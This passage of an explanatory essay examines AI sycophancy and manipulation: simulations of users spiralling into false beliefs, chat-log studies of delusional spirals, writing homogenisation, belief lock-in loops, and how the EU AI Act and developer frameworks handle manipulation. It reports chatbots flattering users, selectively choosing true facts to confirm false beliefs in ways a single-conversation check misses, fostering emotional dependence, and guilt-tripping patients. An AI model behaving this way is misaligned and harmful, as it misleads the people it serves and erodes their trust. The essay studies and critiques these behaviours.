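As a user becomes more confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so more often, and a sycophantic chatbot confirms it more often. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false belief. Very few did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. The rate rose significantly even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

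Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful sycophant can support her whenever at least one of its two facts suggests they are, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. It follows from these numbers that the sycophant's reports tend to push her further from the truth if she is more than about 71% confident that vaccines are dangerous, and back towards it if she is less confident. Roughly 15% of the sycophant's users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with under 1% of those who talked with an impartial chatbot.

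Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. These users spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot, unless the sycophantic chatbot invented support so frequently that they soon noticed. Chatbots that selected true facts misled these users more than chatbots that invented support, presumably because selection was harder to detect.

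A chatbot can be sycophantic while saying only true things, by choosing facts that suit each user's views. Every reply would pass a fact-check, which is a strong argument against judging a chatbot's conduct one conversation at a time. An assessor could catch this fault in its conduct by asking the same question as two users with opposite views and comparing which facts each one gets.

Another limitation of the model is that its user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, whereas most people also have doctors, relatives and newspapers. Suppose that for every reply from an always-sycophantic but truthful chatbot, she hears facts from an impartial source. Once she is nearly certain of the falsehood, each reply moves her 0.28 of a step further from the truth on average (0.64 − 0.36), and each outside fact moves her 0.2 of a step back. One outside fact per reply would not be enough to bring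 her back, but two would. This fits the worry that people are most at risk when they withdraw from everyone else, as Torres did when he cut ties with his family.

### What people's conversations show about spirals

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a similar idea on people, who had to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot behaved as usual, they became more confident but got no closer to the rule. This supports the central step in the model, though being wrong about a puzzle is very different from having a delusion.

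*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on real delusional spirals. It analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

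These people averaged about 250 conversations each, but half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. An assessor who read one of them might have noticed the flattery without realising how far the user's beliefs had already moved. Because the flattery was visible, a good test of conduct would still have given some warning.

The logs can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and Moore and colleagues had no comparison group. People who were already deeply involved may have both expressed more affection and written for longer.

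The reported cases don't show how common the problem is. Chandra and colleagues cite a support organisation that has documented almost 300 cases. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year, so roughly 270,000 people in a billion would develop one each year even without chatbots. Chatbots could be causing many more cases than those documented, or the documented cases could involve people who would have become ill anyway.

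Longer experiments with ordinary users have measured other outcomes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Discussing personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot made people feel good at the time, but it didn't make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives. Three weeks may be too short for a spiral to develop, and a trial designed to produce one would be unethical.

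### Loss of variety in writing and opinion

A chatbot can help each of its users and still make their writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several studies that found this. One of the clearest is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which 293 people wrote very short stories. They were randomly assigned to be allowed no ideas from GPT-4, one idea or up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. An assessor who graded each story separately would have missed the similarity.

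Studies of writing outside experiments are harder to interpret. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of researchers' native languages in their abstracts have weakened since language models arrived. The traces weakened further when a model rewrote the abstracts, but the paper describes that result as an upper limit, because real authors don't all have the same model rewrite everything.

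Using different companies' models may not restore the variety. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that people's writing converges in style even when they use models from different developers. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this example after collecting 750 time metaphors from 15 models. Models may well give similar answers, but how similar the answers seem depends partly on how researchers group them.

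There is fairly good evidence that AI makes writing more uniform, but much weaker evidence that it makes opinions more uniform. Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that language models made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. In the DeliberationBench experiment, people's policy views showed no sign of becoming more alike.

### Feedback loops

Developers train new models partly on what people write and how they rate replies. If earlier models have already influenced those people, a new model may learn its predecessors' opinions and repeat them to users as if they were independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this could entrench a false belief across a whole population.

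In their mathematical model, each person makes her own noisy observations of some quantity and tells the AI system what she believes. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People then count the report as new evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. On each trip round the loop, old opinions come back multiplied by:

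(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and a λ₂ of 0.1, a λ₁ of 0.08 makes the product 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ equal to 0.8. The echo of an old opinion then shrinks each time (0.8, 0.64, 0.51), and new observations eventually correct it. If λ₁ is 0.12, the product is 1.2, and the echo grows (1.2, 1.44, 1.73) until new observations hardly count. The group then becomes more and more confident in a value that depends largely on chance errors in its early observations.

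Qiu and colleagues call a product above 1 a weak requirement, since 100 people and weights just over 0.1 would be enough. But they note that people and systems may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the system averaged people's views, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the system more than themselves. The mathematics shows only that the group would almost never settle on exactly the right value, so it could still end up close.

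They next had 100 copies of a small language model hold opinions on four controversial topics and repeatedly consult an "authority", another copy that saw all their opinions. The group converged on an extreme position every time. This shows the loop can work in ordinary language, but language models playing people may defer to an authority much more than real people would.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and checked whether its trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it did after all three switches they could study. But overall, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users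 of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the messages record what people asked about rather than what they believed, and a new version might have attracted different questions. Versions also differ in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage, which seems right.

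Whether a feedback loop makes everyone alike may depend on how developers personalise their models. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows mathematically that writing style can settle on either one shared norm or a separate norm for each author. A loop may not need to include people. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how one AI system could report a piece of news that other AI systems then absorb and spread.

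### The case for a systemic risk

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) reviews the evidence that these mechanisms together threaten people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs. It groups the dangers under persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops, and argues that each is likely to amplify the others.

Someone who has stopped checking a chatbot's claims is easier to mislead. What they then write may end up in training data, and the next model may repeat it to people who have also stopped checking. If this happens, testing persuasion, cognitive offloading and training data separately would underestimate the danger, but each step needs its own evidence. For example, if a fifth of misled users repeat a false claim in public, and a tenth of those posts influence a later model, the effect may die out before it reaches anyone else.

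Yang and colleagues also think that AI could improve people's reasoning more than any earlier technology has, though they don't expect this to happen by default. The experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories support the claim that it could.

### Reasons for doubt

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think, and that mass persuasion usually fails. One of his examples is Nazi radio propaganda, which increased antisemitism where it was already common and seems to have backfired where it wasn't. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections.

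A chatbot, unlike a radio broadcast, can answer objections, and Mercier thinks good arguments persuade people best in discussion. His theory is therefore compatible with the large effects found in experiments on AI persuasion. It also suggests that sycophancy may be more dangerous than propaganda, since he holds that people readily accept messages that fit what they already believe.

Effects can also fade. In 2006, a campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise its television advertising. The advertisements moved voters substantially, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Fading is less reassuring if people use a chatbot every week. Suppose each week's conversations move opinion by 2 points and half of any shift disappears by the following week. The total approaches 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., or 4 points, and stays there as long as people keep using the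 chatbot. This probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first.

Competition between chatbots could cancel out some of their influence. If one chatbot had 60% of the 12 million people in the pension example and raised their support for the reform by 2 points, while a rival lowered support among the other 40% by 2 points, the net change would be 48,000 people instead of 240,000. But rival models may lean the same way, as the similar effects of the six models in DeliberationBench suggest. If people still pay attention to newspapers, friends and their own experience, these may offset a chatbot's influence more than its competitors do.

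### Panels and staggered releases

A long-run panel study could measure many of these effects. Researchers would recruit perhaps 20,000 regular users, pay a random half of them to stop using chatbots for six months, and test everyone's beliefs and reasoning each month. Comparing the two groups' average opinions would detect drift towards a chatbot's views, and comparing the spread of opinions would detect a loss of variety, which can occur even if the average stays the same. Some people would cheat or drop out, so the researchers would have to compare everyone they had assigned to each group.

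A panel can still miss effects that pass from one person to another. If users repeat a chatbot's opinions to friends who have given it up, both groups change and the difference between them shrinks. A developer could get round this by releasing a new version in some regions before others, and letting chance decide the order. Suppose 20 regions get it in March and another 20 in June, and researchers survey support for the pension reform in all of them:

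| | February | End of May |
|---|---|---|
| New version since March | 50% | 53% |
| Still using the old version | 50% | 51% |

Support rose by 1 point without the new version and by 3 with it, so the new version's estimated effect is 2 points, including anything people passed on to their neighbours. The precision of this estimate depends mainly on the number of regions. If support in each region typically drifts by about 2 points for unrelated reasons, 40 regions would give a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. Ten regions would give about 3 points, too wide to detect a 2-point effect. The comparison ends in June, when every region has the new version, so a developer would have to wait longer between releases to learn about slower changes.

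Neither design isolates a feedback loop, because a new version differs from the old one in too many ways. To isolate the loop, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one on recent data from its users and the other on data from people who rarely use chatbots. The developer would randomly assign the copies to different regions and retrain them several times, the first on new data from users in its regions and the second on new data from non-users in its regions. If opinions narrowed only where the model kept learning from its own users, the loop would be the likely cause. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers.

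## How laws and developers' rules combine conduct and effects

Lawmakers and developers have had to write rules before anyone has run most of these experiments. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI systems combines conduct and effects: it applies only if a system uses a manipulative technique that causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm. Developers mostly handle the two separately, setting thresholds for how much damage a model could do and writing guidelines for how it should talk to people.

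### The EU ban, condition by condition

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act and has applied since February 2025. Guidelines that the European Commission published that month list four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, supplies it for use or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect of these techniques is to distort people's behaviour materially. The distortion has to impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently from how they otherwise would have.
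4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

All four have to hold, and a plausible causal link has to run from the technique to the harm.

As the Commission reads the word "purposefully", the ban also covers techniques that a system learned from its training data, or because people's feedback rewarded them, even if no human intended this. It could therefore apply to the companion chatbot whose algorithm settled on a message about loneliness. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took appropriate steps against any significant harm that was likely, so whether a system counts as manipulative depends partly on how careful its designer was.

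According to *Recital 29*, in the Act's introductory text, the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. A patient who recognises a guilt trip and gives in anyway might still have a complaint.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may not count as deceptive if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, but this excuse is weaker for a system intended for health, education or elections. The Commission also draws on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. So a chatbot that listed a drug's benefits but left out its side effects could be using a deceptive technique without saying anything false.

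Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's decisions. A company that intends to distort decisions can't defend itself by saying that its chatbot learned nothing from the attempt, and good intentions don't remove a company's responsibility for what its chatbot does. It is less clear whether the article covers failed attempts. It refers to techniques that cause people to make a decision, which seems to exclude a guilt trip that everyone ignores. But the Commission thinks it is enough that a technique is capable of distorting behaviour, so a system that is likely to work on others wouldn't be exempt just because one patient resisted it.

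Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects, though they can examine a particular person's case if the manipulation was personalised. Considering the average member largely avoids the problem that nobody can know what one patient would have done without the chatbot.

Authorities decide whether harm is significant by weighing its severity, whether it lasts, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Harm can build up over time, as in one of the Commission's examples, where a companion app makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The ban does not cover a companion app that is more engaging but not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

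### The four patients

The blood-pressure case shows how much depends on the harm condition.

| Version | Banned technique? | Significant harm? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid, better off | No | No | Lawful |
| Candid, breaks a hip | No | Yes | Outside the ban |
| Manipulative, better off | Yes | Not to her | Depends on how likely harm was |
| Manipulative, breaks a hip | Yes | Yes | Probably banned, if the company could have foreseen the harm |

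The candid chatbot doesn't break this rule even when the patient falls, because it used no banned technique. The false deadline is deceptive and the remark about her children is at least arguably manipulative, so whether the other two versions break the rule depends on harm.

Those two patients heard the same words, but since likely harm is enough, an authority couldn't approve the chatbot just because one of them did well. It would have to consider what usually happens to such patients. Suppose the false deadline gets 1,000 people to start the drug who otherwise wouldn't have, and 30 of them have a serious fall as a result. An authority could reasonably call that likely harm and ban the system, including for the 970 who didn't fall. The case for a ban would be much weaker if only one person in 1,000 fell, but the Act sets no numerical threshold.

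The Commission is surprisingly lenient when manipulation is likely to help. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. But a well-being chatbot that exploits people's weaknesses and gets them to exercise dangerously hard would be banned, even if its provider meant well. Someone who judges by conduct will find the exemption for the smoking chatbot hard to accept, particularly as the example doesn't mention whether the smokers agreed to subliminal treatment.

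The harm condition also excludes the small political shifts that a popular chatbot might cause, because the Commission says the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. A chatbot that made 240,000 people more favourable to a pension reform might change a country's law without significantly harming any of them.

Other provisions fill some of the gaps. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so a company that used a false deadline to sell the drug could be breaking the law even if every customer benefited. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects people from systems that exploit their age, disability or social or economic situation. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

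### Enforcement up to December 2026

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, which would need a case before it could rule.

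As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have taken public action over manipulation under the EU AI Act's bans. About a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, but these concerned security, monitoring, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early December the Commission was focused on a new ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

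Divided enforcement may be part of the reason. The AI Office oversees systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee the rest. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their central contact points, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

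Proof is probably a bigger obstacle. An authority has to connect a technique to an impaired decision and the decision to serious harm, and the experiments on guilt appeals show that even the first connection is hard to establish. The Commission accepts existing research and information about real use, so the authority doesn't have to run its own trial, but much of the information about use belongs to the companies.

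### EU rules for models and for children

The ban applies to systems that people use. The EU also imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can be built into thousands of products. Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with those duties.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks. Harmful manipulation is one of them, alongside weapons such as chemical and biological ones, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For each risk, a developer does the following:

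1. It works out how the risk could arise. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this includes writing scenarios of how the harm might happen in practice.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The Code defines harmful manipulation in terms of distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A change in beliefs can therefore be enough to count, and the Code addresses the pension case much better than the ban does. Its weakness is that the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. The Commission has been able to check these judgements since August 2026, when it gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026,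 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would go further for children. Article 14 would require providers of companion apps and general chatbots to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, argues that the article targets the design of the relationship, which the manipulation ban covers only when its conditions on distorted behaviour and harm are met. If the lonely goodbye message were likely to make a child dependent, a regulator could object without showing that it caused a particular bad decision. But it is difficult to show that dependence is likely. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test before release for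 a harm that may emerge only over time.

### Two developers, opposite decisions on persuasion

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own.

DeepMind's threshold is exploratory. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the threshold is meant to track models that people could misuse in this way. Google concluded in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model hadn't reached the threshold, although in the company's own experiments it had changed more minds about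 policy and finance than one-sided cards did. Outperforming a baseline therefore isn't enough to reach the threshold, and the published definition doesn't give a numerical cutoff.

King also reports that success in one domain didn't predict success in another. This is a good reason to test several domains, but it makes a negative result less reassuring, because a model that is weak at selling food supplements might succeed in a domain nobody tested.

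Her definitions don't fit the patient case well. She defines beneficial persuasion as using facts to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Neither definition covers honest persuasion that leads to a bad outcome or manipulation that leads to a good one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as a risk, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o as medium risk mainly because of it. In April 2025, OpenAI limited the framework to risks of harm that is plausible, measurable, new, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and chose to address it through its limits on political campaigning, its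 investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

OpenAI has a point that a framework designed for catastrophes is poorly suited to harm that builds up gradually, but that harm still needs to be addressed somehow. A threshold in the framework can require stronger safeguards before release, whereas a rule in the Model Spec can do so only if OpenAI tests for violations and acts on the results. It failed to do this with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which it released ten days after the revision. OpenAI later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, which gives conduct some of the weight that the framework gives to catastrophic effects.

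### Rules for how a model should talk

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Under its test for manipulation, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. It permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.

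The test works well in the patient's case. A chatbot could readily tell her, "I mentioned strokes because the drug makes them less likely," but admitting "I mentioned your children because guilt makes people give in" would almost certainly spoil the effect. The test also covers a misleading choice of true facts, because telling her what had been left out would correct the omission.

The disclosure test is weaker against open pressure, such as a child's nagging, which is just as effective when disclosed. Relying on the model's own judgement is also a problem, because a model that justified harmful replies as good for the user, as those trained by Williams and colleagues did, might be comfortable disclosing its influence.

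Under the constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking, but relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, whereas someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get help that builds them. This approach fits the evidence on tutoring, but it is hard to apply because a model often has to infer what the person wants from a sentence or two.

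The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec start instead from whose goals the model is serving. The model shouldn't steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasising some viewpoints. It also shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This rule on withholding information is close to the test of whether a missing fact would have changed a reasonable patient's decision.

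The Model Spec treats persuasion on a user's behalf separately. A model may write a persuasive political speech for a general audience, but shouldn't tailor political manipulation to particular individuals or groups. The distinction is a sensible precaution. The evidence for it is mixed, however, because personalisation added little to a chatbot's influence in several experiments.

Both documents are mainly about conduct, and neither gives outsiders a way to prove a violation or get a remedy. If a model misleads a patient, she can complain to the company, which decides whether its own rules were good enough.

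### A right not to be manipulated

In his book *Manipulation* (2025), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated, which would give the patient a stronger position. He understands manipulation roughly as trickery that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The patient would therefore have a complaint even if the drug suits her, because the chatbot didn't respect her capacity to make the decision herself. The right would cover the beneficial guilt trip that the EU's ban probably misses.

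The main objection is that nobody can say precisely what the right forbids, and that people who fear a penalty will avoid legitimate persuasion too. A frank warning that untreated high blood pressure can kill is an appeal to fear, but it may also be exactly what a patient needs to hear. Suppose a company thinks such warnings carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a €35 million fine. The expected cost is €35,000, and the company gains very little from frankness, so its lawyers will probably recommend something blander, and the patients who would have benefited from the warning won't know they missed it.

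Sunstein takes vagueness seriously and would start with the most egregious cases, such as tricks that take people's money or time without their real consent. This answers much of the objection, but the right loses some of its appeal because, once again, no one is responsible for the borderline cases.

Lawmakers could instead name particular outputs and require safeguards against them, as the EU does in its new ban on non-consensual sexual images. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban applies if a system's purpose is to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider isn't liable merely because its system could produce one. A similar rule could cover invented deadlines or fake medical credentials, though not guilt trips, because some guilt is deserved. It would leave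 honest warnings alone, and an authority could test for violations without proving that anyone was harmed.

The table compares the rules, including the two proposals.

| Rule | What counts | Who must show what | Cases it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A banned technique, an impaired decision, and actual or likely significant harm | Authorities must establish every condition; a company can point to its safeguards | Manipulation that does no serious harm; slight shifts among many people |
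| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The risk that a model could manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers | The developer must assess the risk and justify accepting it | Harm to a few ordinary users; less advanced models |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Simulated relationships likely to make minors dependent | Providers must avoid such designs | Adults; manipulation that doesn't involve a relationship |
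| Google DeepMind's threshold | The ability to change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | Google tests its own models | Manipulation on a smaller scale; domains it hasn't tested |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Severe, measurable harm that is sudden or irreversible | OpenAI tests its own models, but not for persuasion | Persuasion of every kind |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Hidden agendas, misleading omissions, targeted political manipulation | OpenAI checks its own models | Honest answers that regularly lead to bad decisions |
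| Anthropic's constitution | Influence the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing; reliance the user wouldn't endorse | Anthropic checks its own models | Open pressure; manipulation the model has learned to justify |
| Sunstein's right (proposed) | Trickery that doesn't respect reflective choice | Probably the person manipulated, who must prove the trickery | Honest influence with bad effects; borderline cases, if the right begins with the worst ones |
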